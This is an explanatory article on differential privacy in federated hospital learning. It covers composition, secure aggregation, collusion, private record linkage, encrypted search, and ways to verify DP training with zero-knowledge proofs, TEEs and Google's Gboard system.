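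Whether 49 percent is reassuring depends on the standard. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, counts an attack as a genuine threat only if its precision is very high or perfect. That standard may suit a court, but an insurer can act on much less certainty. An answer that raises the probability that Ana has heart failure from 1 to 49 percent could harm her even though she can deny having the condition.

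The deniability argument also depends on the attacker knowing only a few common facts. Someone who has Ana's admission dates and blood test results is unlikely to confuse her with anyone else, but probably knows her diagnosis already. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) raises a similar objection that if everyone in a membership test has lung cancer, learning which of them a researcher randomly selected for training reveals nothing about their health. Revealing membership is therefore most harmful when an attacker can describe a record in detail but doesn't know what the people in the dataset have in common. An employer with Ana's sick-leave dates and the results of a company health check might be in that position.

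The low figures from Jebreel and colleagues are also averages, and some records were still badly exposed despite the precautions. For 401 images, in at least one of the 12 repeated runs, the attack detected the image in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on it, with no false alarms in the 128 models trained without it. No image met this much stricter test in all 12 runs, so which records were exposed depended partly on chance.

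Domingo-Ferrer's argument is most convincing for a model trained once on a huge, varied dataset, when attackers can only query it and know little about their targets. The results of Hayes and colleagues are consistent with this. But Domingo-Ferrer accepts that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable, that outliers are easier to identify, and that federated learning gives attackers access to gradients. The hospitals use federated learning on a small medical dataset with many unusual patients, so the argument offers them little reassurance.

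If training with ε = 2 would reduce accuracy too much, the hospitals could still use DP-SGD with a much larger ε. In the experiments by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD with ε above 3,000 lowered accuracy by about six percentage points compared with no defence, and reduced the TPR for the most exposed records from 100 to 2.7 percent. With such a large ε, however, the hospitals could no longer promise Ana any meaningful limit on what a better attack might find.

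## When do separate guarantees add up to one?

If the hospitals keep their noise, they have two proofs. One limits what the noisy totals reveal about any record, and the other shows that secure aggregation reveals nothing except those totals. Ana can treat the two as a single guarantee under certain conditions, which someone has to check because two correct privacy proofs can together provide no privacy.

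### Why ε values add

Take two procedures, M₁ and M₂, that satisfy DP with ε₁ and ε₂ and with δ = 0. Run both on the same data, with fresh random numbers for each. The probability of getting output a from M₁ and b from M₂ is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the two limits multiply:

Pr[M₁(D) = a] × Pr[M₂(D) = b] ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × Pr[M₁(D′) = a] × Pr[M₂(D′) = b]

Nonzero δ values add up too. The rule still holds when someone chooses M₂ after seeing the output of M₁. Bai, He and colleagues point out in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) that without such a rule, complex systems would be intractable to analyse, because engineers would have to study every combination of parts from scratch.

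Adding ε values gives a valid bound but often overstates the privacy loss. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) calls this basic rule overly conservative for machine learning, where one training run combines thousands of steps. For Gaussian guarantees, the squares of the μ values add up instead. If the hospitals train a second model on the same records, μ rises from 0.45 to 0.45 × √2 ≈ 0.64. This corresponds to ε ≈ 2.9 at δ = 10^-6, whereas the basic rule gives 4.

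### A coin used twice

Let s be 1 if Ana drinks and 0 if she doesn't. A computer flips a fair coin to get r, which is also 0 or 1, and sends two messages. The first is r, and the second is s XOR r, which is 0 if s and r are equal and 1 if they differ.

The message r does not depend on whether Ana drinks. The message s XOR r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whether or not she drinks. Each message therefore satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. But anyone who has both can compute r XOR (s XOR r) = s and learn for certain whether Ana drinks.

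The adding rule would give ε = 0 + 0 = 0, while the true ε is infinite. The rule fails because both messages depend on the same coin, so the probability of a pair is not the product of the two messages' probabilities. With a separate coin for each message, the pair would reveal nothing.

Secure aggregation deliberately uses the same arithmetic, so reusing a mask in a later round leaks information. In the earlier example, a hospital added a mask of 40 to its value of 5 and sent 45. If its next value is 9 and it uses the same mask, it sends 49, and the server's operator can subtract 45 to learn that the hospital's value rose by 4.

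Reused noise can undo differential privacy in the same way. A hospital might publish a noisy count of its patients, delete Ana's record at her request, and publish the count again. If the program uses the same random seed both times, the counts might be 20,003.7 and 20,002.7. Either count alone hides Ana's presence well, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and leaves exactly 1.

Reusing noise is sometimes harmless. Publishing the same noisy count twice reveals nothing new, whereas publishing two counts with fresh noise would let people average some of the noise away. The hospitals can add up separate guarantees if each procedure uses fresh randomness. Otherwise, they have to analyse all the messages as the output of one procedure.

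### When the data provide the randomness

Differential privacy compares datasets with and without Ana's record. This comparison is less meaningful when other people's records contain clues about her. Bai and colleagues give the example of an infectious disease. If Ana infected her family, then even after her record is deleted, theirs suggest that she was ill.

Pufferfish is a family of privacy definitions for such data. A designer lists pairs of secrets, such as "Ana is ill" and "Ana is not ill", and a set of initial beliefs an attacker might hold about the data. The definition guarantees that, for each of those beliefs, seeing the output changes the odds between the two secrets in each pair by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0, the attacker learns nothing about any listed secret.

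These guarantees do not add up in general. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the data are one bit per patient, and the attacker thinks of each bit as a fair coin flip. For three patients with bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, the procedure flips a coin of its own and publishes one of two things:

- A: the pair x₁ XOR x₂ and x₁ XOR x₃
- B: the single bit x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃

Suppose the true bits are (1, 0, 1). Output A is (1, 0), which fits only the datasets (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Both were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that any patient has a 1 is still one half. Output B is 0, which also leaves every patient's chance at one half. A single run therefore has a Pufferfish ε of 0.

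An attacker who sees both outputs can XOR the two bits of A to get x₂ XOR x₃ = 1, then XOR that result with B to get x₁ = 1. The other two bits then follow from A. The procedure chooses between A and B at random, so it takes an average of three runs to produce both and expose the whole dataset.

Fresh coin flips don't help here, because the procedure's coin only decides what to publish. The attacker's uncertainty about the other patients' bits hides Ana's bit, and those bits are the same in every run. The procedure would fail differential privacy on its first run, because differential privacy treats the data as fixed, and changing one patient's bit changes output A with certainty.

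Bai and colleagues also found that two obvious remedies can fail. Adding more secrets doesn't help in the example above, because every bit is already a listed secret. Covering a range of beliefs close to the designer's best guess doesn't solve the problem either. They built a procedure that has a finite ε for one run but still reveals the secret after an average of three runs.

They then proved, for finitely many possible datasets and δ = 0, that any constraints a designer adds to make Pufferfish ε values add up must have the form of differential privacy (DP) if they are to survive later processing of the outputs. In practice, a designer can therefore start from a DP procedure and convert its ε into a Pufferfish ε, which will then add up. The conversion depends on how strongly one person's data can affect other people's. For example, one person's illness might greatly change the odds that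 a few relatives are ill but barely change the odds for acquaintances. They conjecture, but have not proved, that similar results hold when δ is above zero.

The team concedes that its examples are pathological, and no hospital would publish parities of its patients' drinking habits. Still, the examples show that bounds on how much each release can change an attacker's beliefs can't simply be added together. The hospitals should therefore record the DP guarantee of each release, add up those guarantees, and only then convert the total into a risk figure for Ana.

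### From a secure protocol to a slightly larger δ

The hospitals' combination is different because secure aggregation doesn't satisfy differential privacy (DP). The server's operator sees five masked updates and the public part of the key exchange that produced the masks. DP must hold against every possible attacker, including one with unlimited computing power, who could use this information to work out the masks and read every update.

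Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, solved this by restricting the definition to attackers with realistic computing power. To apply it to the hospitals, let F(D) be the noisy totals, which satisfy (ε, δ)-DP, and let V(D) be everything the operator sees. The security proof for the aggregation protocol provides a simulator, Sim, which needs only F(D) to produce a convincing fake of V(D). Let η be the largest gap that any efficient test T can find between the real view and the fake, measured as the difference in how often T answers "yes". Three steps connect D to D′:

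1. Replace the real view with the fake one, at a cost of η: Pr[T(V(D)) = yes] ≤ Pr[T(Sim(F(D))) = yes] + η.
2. Replace D with D′. The simulator only processes the output of a DP procedure, so its fake satisfies the same guarantee: Pr[T(Sim(F(D))) = yes] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(Sim(F(D′))) = yes] + δ.
3. Replace the fake view with the real one: Pr[T(Sim(F(D′))) = yes] ≤ Pr[T(V(D′)) = yes] + η.

The η from step 3 passes through the factor e^ε from step 2. Together the steps give

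Pr[T(V(D)) = yes] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(V(D′)) = yes] + δ + (1 + e^ε)η

So the protocol keeps the hospitals' ε, and its δ grows by (1 + e^ε)η. With ε = 2 and η = 2^-40, the increase is about 7.6 × 10^-12, far below the hospitals' δ of 10^-6. If each of 1,000 training rounds has its own η of that size, the total increase is still below 10^-8.

The same η adds more to δ when ε is large. With the 2020 census's ε of 19.61, an η of 2^-40 would add about 0.0003 to δ, which is too much for any sizeable dataset. Stronger cryptography solves this easily. Capano and colleagues give 2^-128 as a typical failure probability, which would add a negligible amount even at the census's ε.

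The inequality is one of two definitions that Mironov and colleagues propose. This testing definition requires that no efficient test can distinguish neighbouring datasets by more than ε and a negligible δ allow. The other, the simulation definition, requires that there be a true DP procedure whose output no efficient test can distinguish from the real view. The three steps show that a system that meets the simulation definition also meets the testing definition. Whether the reverse is true was an open question for years. *SoK: Computational and Distributed Differential Privacy for MPC* (Meisingseth and Rechberger, 2025) reports that a 2023 result showed it isn't, under plausible but non-standard cryptographic assumptions.

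Large companies already use this combination. Capano and colleagues report that Google uses noise and masked updates to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and that Apple uses DP with secure aggregation to learn which scenes people often photograph. In each case, the joint guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The simulator has to reproduce everything the observer sees. If the operator can also measure how long each hospital takes, and the simulator ignores timing, the guarantee doesn't cover what the timing reveals.
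- The attacker's computing power must stay limited. An operator could store the masked updates and break the key exchange years later. Each hospital's update would then have only a fifth of the intended noise variance.
- The participants must behave as the security proof assumes. A proof for participants who follow the rules doesn't cover one who cheats. Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid (2025), in *Practical Two-party Computational Differential Privacy with Active Security*, call the available definitions for protocols "somewhat ill-suited" to two data holders who need protection against cheating.
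- The noise must have the distribution that the DP proof assumes. Computers work with limited precision and can only approximate a normal distribution. Engineers can add the probability of an overflow or rounding failure to δ, as Capano and colleagues describe, but somebody has to calculate it.
- Both proofs must describe the same output. A DP proof for the finished model alone would be no use against the server's operator, who sees a total from every round.

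Even a published proof can rely on a definition that its protocol doesn't fully meet. Meisingseth and Rechberger discuss a 2022 protocol with which two parties compute a DP histogram. Its security argument uses a definition that requires δ = 0 and no errors, but the protocol has a small δ and a small chance of error. The protocol's designers adapted the definition without saying so. The protocol may still be good, but a reader who looked up the definition would find a guarantee that the protocol doesn't give.

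Separate guarantees don't add up to one without the noise. Mironov and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a string of bits and use a secure protocol to count the positions where the strings differ. If Alice flips her first bit and runs the protocol again, the count goes up or down by one, so she learns Bob's first bit. She can repeat this for every position. Each run reveals only the count, as the protocol's proof guarantees, but together the runs reveal Bob's entire string.

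### Hospitals that pool their noise

The derivation above was for the server's operator. The other hospitals know more, because each can subtract its own share of the noise from the total. Meisingseth and Rechberger define the view of a group of colluding parties to include the random numbers those parties drew, which changes the hospitals' ε.

If two of the five hospitals collude, three fifths of the noise variance remains. The standard deviation falls to √(3/5) ≈ 0.77 times its intended value, so μ rises by a factor of 1 / 0.77 ≈ 1.3, from 0.45 to 0.58. At the same δ of 10^-6, ε rises from 2 to about 2.7.

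| Colluding hospitals | Noise variance left | ε for everyone else's patients | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Standard deviation of total noise needed to keep ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 3.0% | 1.0 × current |
| 1 | 80% | 2.3 | 3.4% | 1.1 × current |
| 2 | 60% | 2.7 | 4.0% | 1.3 × current |
| 3 | 40% | 3.3 | 5.3% | 1.6 × current |
| 4 | 20% | 4.9 | 9.3% | 2.2 × current |

These figures use the Gaussian curve and assume that σ is fairly large. When σ is near 1, the random choice of batches makes the privacy loss grow faster than in these figures as the noise decreases.

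The second row is a problem for the hospitals because it requires no collusion. Any single hospital can subtract its own noise, so the advertised ε of 2 holds against the server's operator and outside doctors but not against someone at another participating hospital. The same loss happens by accident if a hospital goes offline before it adds its noise, and the guarantee then weakens against everyone.

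The remedy is to decide in advance how many colluders to allow for. To keep ε = 2 against two colluders, each hospital would add a third of the required variance instead of a fifth. If nobody colludes, the total has more noise than necessary, as the last column of the table shows. To allow for four colluders, each hospital would add the full variance itself and rely on no other hospital to protect its patients.

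Another option is to generate the noise inside a secure computation, so that nobody knows any part of it that they could subtract. Capano and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with DP. In the most common design, each participant adds a share of the noise, because this has little overhead. None of the systems had several servers jointly generate the noise for gradients inside a secure computation, probably because of the overhead.

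### Matching patients between two hospitals

A patient's personal ε depends on how many records they have, and a hospital can count only the records it holds. If Ana was also treated elsewhere, the two hospitals need to find out that they share a patient without revealing their other patients to each other. This task, called private record linkage, is hard because names and dates contain errors, so exact matching isn't enough.

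A secure protocol can compare every record at one hospital with every record at the other and reveal only the matches. *Composing Differential Privacy and Secure Computation* (He, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2017) reports a measured time of 77 milliseconds per comparison. At that rate, if each hospital had 20,000 records, the 400 million comparisons would take almost a year.

To save time, programs usually sort records into bins, for instance by year of birth, and compare only records in corresponding bins. But the number of comparisons depends on how many patients are in each bin, which the other hospital isn't supposed to learn. Several teams had therefore added DP noise to the bin sizes before running the secure comparisons. They added dummy records to a bin if the noise was positive and removed real ones at random if it was negative.

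Both parts of this design were sound, but the complete protocol had no guarantee because it did not meet the definition of either differential privacy or secure computation. Differential privacy doesn't allow a protocol to reveal anything exactly, and this one revealed the exact list of matches. It also revealed noisy bin sizes, while secure computation allows a protocol to reveal only its output.

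He et al. showed that this was more than a technicality. In a rough version of their proof, one hospital has a bin of 99 patients who all match someone at the other hospital, and it also has Ana, who matches nobody. Ana is either in the same bin as the 99 or alone in another. With ε = 1.6, the other hospital sees bin sizes of 1 and 99 and finds all 99 matches.

If Ana is alone, this happens when both noise values are zero, which has a probability of about 14 percent. If she is with the 99, the noise must have added a dummy to the empty bin and removed one of the 100 records from the full bin. The removed record must also have been Ana's, which has a chance of only 1 in 100, because otherwise a match would be missing. The other hospital's observation is therefore about 500 times more likely if Ana is alone, whereas ε = 1.6 allows a factor of about 5. The noise protected the bin sizes, but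 removing records linked Ana's presence to the exact list of matches.

He and colleagues repaired this in two steps. They first changed the protocol so that it only adds dummy records and never removes real ones. To do this, they centred the noise well above zero and treated the rare negative values as zero, which adds a small δ to the guarantee. They then defined output-constrained differential privacy, which covers the whole protocol and compares only datasets that produce the same exact output. For record linkage, two neighbouring datasets have the same size and the same matches, and differ in one patient who matches nobody. The probability of anything the other hospital's computers could detect may differ between the two by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. These guarantees add up when the hospitals run one such protocol after another.

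The definition doesn't protect patients who match, since the protocol is meant to reveal them. It also assumes that both hospitals use their real lists. A hospital that added a fake record with Ana's details to its list would learn whether she was a patient at the other hospital. This wouldn't break any guarantee, because if she were a patient there, she would count as a match.

In tests with 5,000 records on each side, comparing every pair would have taken more than 22 days. With ε = 1.6, the new protocol found every match in 80 hours, about a seventh of the time. Cryptography took all but two minutes of that. The savings grow with the data. On 16 days of New York taxi trips, with about 300,000 pickups a day, the protocol needed over 100 times fewer comparisons than the all-pairs method at ε = 0.1, and about 1,000 times fewer at ε = 1.6. These figures count comparisons rather than running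 time. Eighty hours for 5,000 records is still slow, so the paper's lasting contribution is probably the definition more than the speed.

### Searching encrypted records

A joint guarantee can also be correct but protect the wrong thing. A hospital might keep its records encrypted on a cloud company's server and search them there, for example for all patients aged 60 to 70. The server can't read the records, but it sees which ones each search returns, which is called the access pattern. Attackers have used this pattern to work out the searches and the data. Hiding it completely is possible but uses a lot of bandwidth, so some designers settled for making it differentially private.

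Pöllman and Tang (2025), in *Differentially Private Access in Encrypted Search*, used real datasets to attack two such schemes for range searches, published in 2019 and 2022. They concluded that this kind of protection either falls short of strong security or gives weak security while greatly reducing efficiency or correctness. *Sprinkle Differential Privacy on a Bit of Everything* (2026), a talk at the Real World Crypto conference that appears to present the same work, reports that the attacks approximately reconstructed the datasets even though the schemes satisfied their version of DP.

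The DP proofs were correct. As with property inference, limiting the influence of one record or search does not hide facts about the population. That is fine for published statistics, but a hospital that encrypts its database wants to hide those facts from the server too. If 3,000 of its patients are in their sixties and the noise changes the number of records a search for them returns by a few dozen, the server still learns how many there are to within about 1 percent. Enough such searches could let it estimate the makeup of the whole database fairly well without violating the guarantee for any one patient.

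Adding noise to a doctor's searches protects them less when the doctor repeats a search. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the server can average out the noise over the repeated searches, and the ε values add up. If the system reuses the same noise for the same search, the server learns that the doctor is looking for the same thing again, which may itself be sensitive.

Le and Hoang (2026), in *Efficient Single-Round Obfuscation of Search and Result Patterns in Searchable Encryption*, agree that earlier DP schemes either protect searches too little or have too much overhead. Their scheme, FROST, hides both which records a search returns and whether two searches are the same. Its keyword searches are up to 10,000 times faster than those of earlier DP schemes and use up to 1,000 times less bandwidth. Le and Hoang report strong resistance to all known statistical attacks of this type.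 A hospital that adopted FROST would still need to check what the scheme's DP guarantee covers, because the two schemes that Pöllman and Tang attacked also had valid DP guarantees.

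## Can an outsider check that the promised mechanism ran?

Suppose the hospitals publish ε = 2, but an engineer halves the noise because the model then predicts readmissions better. This doubles μ from 0.45 to 0.9 and raises ε to about 4.3 at the same δ. Ana can't see the difference, because the trained model is a list of numbers with either amount of noise.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that institutions often have an incentive to skip DP or accept a large ε, and can also get the noise wrong by accident. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 audit of Apple's DP software, which reported that one component was running with DP switched off.

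### Why querying the model isn't enough

A statistical audit with little access can miss a large shortfall in noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention an audit that found a lower bound of 1.6 on ε for a model with a proved ε of 8. That audit would not have contradicted a claim of ε = 2.

Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that queries alone can never confirm a DP guarantee, however many the tester makes. Their proof constructs an interface with a back door that relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each query has space for a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the interface returns the entire training dataset. Otherwise, it returns the usual private answer. A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, and so can't distinguish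 this interface from one without the back door using any realistic amount of computing.

The result means that convincing evidence of a DP guarantee has to come from the training process, which the trainer usually wants to keep secret. It does not imply that real models contain such back doors.

### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing why. Here, the trainer proves that they ran DP-SGD with the agreed settings on some dataset and got this model, without showing the sceptic the data or the model.

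Shamsabadi and colleagues designed such a proof for a trainer and an auditor:

1. The trainer commits to the data by sending the auditor a kind of sealed envelope. The auditor can't read the contents, and the trainer can't change them later.
2. The two parties jointly create a random seed, from which the program derives the batches and the noise.
3. The trainer proves that DP-SGD, run on the committed data with this seed, produces the model. The proof covers the choice of batches, each record's gradient and clipping, the noise, the updates and the number of steps.

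Neither the trainer nor the auditor should choose the seed alone. The trainer could train a hundred times with different seeds and keep the most accurate model, probably one whose noise reduced accuracy unusually little. If the auditor chose the seed, they would know the noise and could subtract it. So the trainer first commits to a random number k, the auditor replies with a random number r, and the seed is k XOR r. Neither can steer the seed, because the trainer fixes k before seeing r and the auditor chooses r without knowing k. The auditor never learns k, so they can't work out the noise.

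With this method, the team trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 91 percent accuracy in about 100 hours, with a certified ε of 0.55 at δ = 10^-5. Ge and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at more than 1,000 times ordinary training in some cases, even for models with only 10 million parameters.

Proofs of ordinary training, without clipping or noise, can be faster to generate. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in less than a second for a network of 10 million parameters and batches of 64 examples. A graphics chip probably computes the update itself in about a millisecond, so proving it could still slow training several hundredfold.

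A proof can be very quick to check even when it is slow to produce. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) produces a proof for each training step and folds it into the proof of all earlier steps. The final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes however long the training lasted, and checking it takes 2 to 5 milliseconds. The trainer's work still grows in proportion to the number of examples. Anyone, including Ana, can check this proof, whereas only the auditor who took part can check the proof in the scheme of Shamsabadi and colleagues.

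Abdolmaleki and colleagues also argue that a trainer could weaken the early steps and still pass the older check. This seems mistaken, since the older proof covers every step too. The practical advantage of step-by-step proofs is that they reveal cheating during training. In a federation, each hospital could attach a proof that it had clipped its gradients and added its fifth of the noise, and the server could reject any update without one. The hospitals would also have to tie each proof to the masked update that the server receives, since the server isn't supposed to see the unmasked one.

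### An algorithm that is easier to check

Bell and colleagues reduced the work of checking by changing the training algorithm. Their method is for convex problems, which have a single valley, such as logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Finding the lowest point of the valley can take many steps, but checking that a given point is the lowest takes only one measurement of the slope.

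The algorithm solves a series of minimization problems on smaller and smaller portions of the data. Each problem penalizes moving far from the previous solution, which limits how far one record can shift the answer, and the algorithm adds noise in proportion to that limit. The verifier checks only that each solution is close enough to the minimum and that the noise is correct.

With the hospitals' 100,000 records, a verifier would check 100,000 gradients and 17 rounds of noise. A DP-SGD run with 10,000 steps and batches of 1 percent would require checking 10 million gradients and 10,000 rounds of noise. In a test with logistic regression on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. The method doesn't work for neural networks, but a readmission model could well be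 a logistic regression.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof of training shows that an agreed program was executed, but it doesn't detect mistakes in what was agreed. Shamsabadi and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of the privacy accounting. They also note that their program forms batches by shuffling the data and splitting it, a common practice that doesn't quite match the random sampling the privacy accounting is based on. The certified ε therefore depends on an approximation that the cryptography does not check.

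The trainer also chooses the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this control lets a trainer weaken the protection of particular people even when every certified step runs correctly.

### Spot checks on untrusted chips

Running the whole training program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes less computation than proving each multiplication, and remote attestation identifies the program. But training can be slow, because large models need graphics chips and only recent chips support TEEs efficiently. Ge and colleagues estimate that training inside an ordinary processor's TEE takes 8 to 9 times as long for language models and 20 times as long for an image classifier.

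Their system divides the work. The processor's TEE holds the model and the random seeds, and an untrusted graphics chip calculates the gradients. Each step goes as follows:

1. The TEE determines which records belong in the batch.
2. The graphics chip calculates each record's gradient, clips it to length C, averages the batch and commits to the result.
3. The TEE rejects any average longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding. An honest average can't be longer, because none of the clipped gradients is.
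4. The TEE makes a secret random choice, with a 10 percent chance of checking this step. If it does, it recalculates the average from the same records and compares the two.
5. The TEE adds the noise and updates the model. Only then does it reveal the seed for that step's noise, so that the graphics chip can update its own copy.

The order matters because if the trainer knew in advance which steps the TEE would check, it could cheat on the others. If it knew the noise in advance, it could choose a false gradient to cancel that noise. The checks run while training continues, but the TEE issues a certificate only after all of them pass.

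In one test, the team fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One pass through the data took 31 minutes without checks, 35 minutes with them and an estimated 4.4 hours entirely inside the TEE. Across eight combinations of language model and task, checking 10 percent of steps had an overhead of 4.4 to 14.9 percent, and checking 15 percent had an overhead of 11.7 to 30.2 percent. For image classification, checking only 5 percent of steps had an overhead of 30.6 percent.

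This design protects people from those who receive the model, but not from the company that trains it. The company keeps the raw data on its own graphics chips and learns the noise after each step, so the hospitals couldn't use the design as it stands to protect Ana from their server's operator.

### What is proved about the spot checks

If 10 percent of training steps are checked at random, a trainer who cheats on one step has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. A trainer who cheats on M steps escapes with probability 0.9^M, which is 35 percent for 10 steps and 0.5 percent for 50. This result is proven, and it holds even if the trainer adapts its behaviour during training, provided the TEE's random choices remain secret until the trainer has committed.

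The two chips add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes even honest results differ slightly, and a verifier that demanded an exact match would reject even honest trainers. But a dishonest trainer could hide a small change within any tolerance, and thousands of small changes add up. The TEE therefore keeps a running total of the differences and aborts if the total exceeds a limit. It recalculates unusually large differences at higher precision and accepts only a limited number of them. The team proved that, with 95 percent probability, the hidden changes in a whole run add up to at most 5.5 times C for RoBERTa models and 9.5 times C for GPT-2 models.

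The rest of the argument relies on experiments. The checks may miss cheating on fewer than 50 steps, so the team needed to show that a trainer gains little from it. They tried three attacks that push the private model towards one trained without noise.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Checks catch 50 forged steps with probability 99.5% | Proof |
| Pushes hidden within the tolerance stay below a total limit | Proof, with a 5% chance of failure |
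| 50 forged steps gain little accuracy | Three attacks on six tasks: less than 1 point on five tasks and about 2.3 on the sixth |
| Sparse cheating reveals no more about members | Two membership attacks on two datasets |

The membership result is the weakest. One membership attack had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52 at ε = 2 with or without cheating, compared with 0.62 for models trained without DP. But such averages can be low even when a few people are badly exposed, as Aerni and colleagues found, and the cheating that the team tested was designed to improve accuracy, not to expose anyone.

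The paper's own theorem shows how much worse a targeted attack could be. If a trainer forges M of T steps on a dataset of N records, and does so in the most revealing way, then approximately

new ε / old ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

For 100,000 records, 10,000 steps and a single forged step, the ratio is about 2,000. The noise in each step is only large enough to hide one record's small share of an average, whereas someone who forges an average can use its entire permitted length to signal whether Ana is in the data. The approximation is rough at this scale, but an ε of 4,000 provides no useful privacy guarantee. The checks would miss the forged step nine times out of ten.

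Ge and colleagues reply that a company that wants a better model has no reason to do this. That is partly persuasive, since a company that wanted to expose Ana already has her record and could publish it. The certificate is good evidence that the trainer hasn't departed from the promised mechanism to gain accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model satisfies ε = 2.

How much accuracy an attacker gains by forging steps depends on ε. With 120 forged steps, the best attack on an image classifier gained less than one percentage point of accuracy at ε = 2, but at ε = 8 it raised accuracy from 72 to 85 percent. Checking 10 percent of steps would almost certainly detect an attack with 120 forgeries. At 2 percent, the lower of the two rates the team timed for this classifier, about one such attack in eleven would go undetected.

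### Google's keyboard

Google uses a more complete arrangement in production to train the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the older system, phones calculated gradients and used secure aggregation to hide them from the server. A determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what the server did with the summed gradients.

In the new system, which *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes, phones upload the training examples themselves, in encrypted form. That sounds like a step backwards for privacy, so the protection depends on who can decrypt them:

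1. An engineer writes the training program, and Google publishes it in an access policy. The policy contains the program's full text and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it. It goes into a public transparency log, where anyone can read it.
2. A key service, which itself runs on a group of TEEs, creates the encryption keys. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that both the key service's software and the access policy are in the log.
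3. The phone encrypts its examples and ties them to that policy.
4. On Google's servers, a TEE loads the program and sends an attestation report to the key service, which releases the decryption key only if the software matches the policy. This TEE can share the work with others after checking their reports.
5. The program trains the model with DP and releases noisy versions of it, called checkpoints, to Google's engineers. They never see the decrypted examples.

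Crashes create a less obvious risk, because an operator who could restart the program from an earlier round could average away the noise. Suppose a program releases a checkpoint every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. Restarting it from round 150 would release the checkpoints for rounds 160 to 200 again with fresh noise. If the operator repeated this until there were 100 copies of the same checkpoint, averaging them would reduce the noise tenfold.

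To prevent such replays, the program saves encrypted recovery data after each round, and the key service records which recovery data go with the latest release. The TEE cannot publish a checkpoint without updating that record in the same operation. After the crash in round 206, the program can resume only from data saved in rounds 200 to 205. The decryption keys also expire, for example after 30 days, although the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

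### More phones and less noise

Phones do much less work in the new system. In the older one, a phone had to be charging, on WiFi and free when the server needed it. When Google trained a Japanese model this way for 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that had been available at some point contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

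More contributors also mean better privacy, because the training method needs less noise when each phone takes fewer turns in training and those turns are further apart. Each model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, or 19.5 million turns. That is an average of 2.3 turns per phone for 8.5 million phones, compared with 1.1 for 17.8 million uploads.

For one English model, for example, a phone in the older system could have taken part in up to eight rounds by round 5,000, as few as 561 rounds apart. In the new system it took part in at most three, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To meet the same privacy budget, the older system would have needed almost twice as much noise, with a noise multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16.

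Google then compared the new English model with the one already in use, in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215 zCDP. The smaller budget comes from having all the uploads before training starts, which lets the program plan each phone's turns; the TEE doesn't reduce the budget by itself.

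### Converting zCDP to ε

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, is another way to limit how much one unit of data can change the output. For a possible output o, define the privacy loss as

L = ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o])

Differential privacy with δ = 0 requires L to be at most ε for every output. With zCDP, L can be large if large values are rare enough. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every α > 1, the average over outputs drawn from M(D) satisfies

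E[e^((α − 1)L)] ≤ e^((α − 1)αρ)

A large α gives more weight to outputs that reveal a lot, so the condition limits both typical and extreme losses. For normally distributed noise, ρ is μ²/2, which makes the hospitals' ρ about 0.1. Values of ρ add, so training two models on the same data with ρ = 0.215 each gives a total of 0.43.

A standard formula converts ρ to ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

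For Google's models, δ = 10^-10 is cautious because it is a thousand times smaller than one divided by ten million phones, or 10^-7. With ρ = 0.215, the formula gives ε = 0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23.03) ≈ 4.7.

| | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| ρ (zCDP) | 0.215 | 0.641 |
| ε at δ = 10^-10 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| μ | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Highest TPR at 1% FPR | 4.7% | 12% |

The last two rows assume that all the protection comes from normally distributed noise. Because ρ grows with the square of μ, cutting the budget ρ to a third lowers μ only by a factor of 1.7, which is still a substantial improvement. The privacy unit is a device, so the guarantee is stronger than one covering a single typed sentence, but someone who types on two phones counts as two units.

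### What an outsider still has to trust

Google's design lets outsiders check much more than before, but several things still depend on trust or on someone doing the work:

- The chips. The TEEs come from AMD and Intel, and the guarantee fails if they do.
- The phone's own software, which performs the checks before uploading. If it skipped them, the public log would look exactly the same.
- The link between source code and fingerprint. Google publishes the source in a form that others can rebuild, but somebody has to rebuild it and compare the results.
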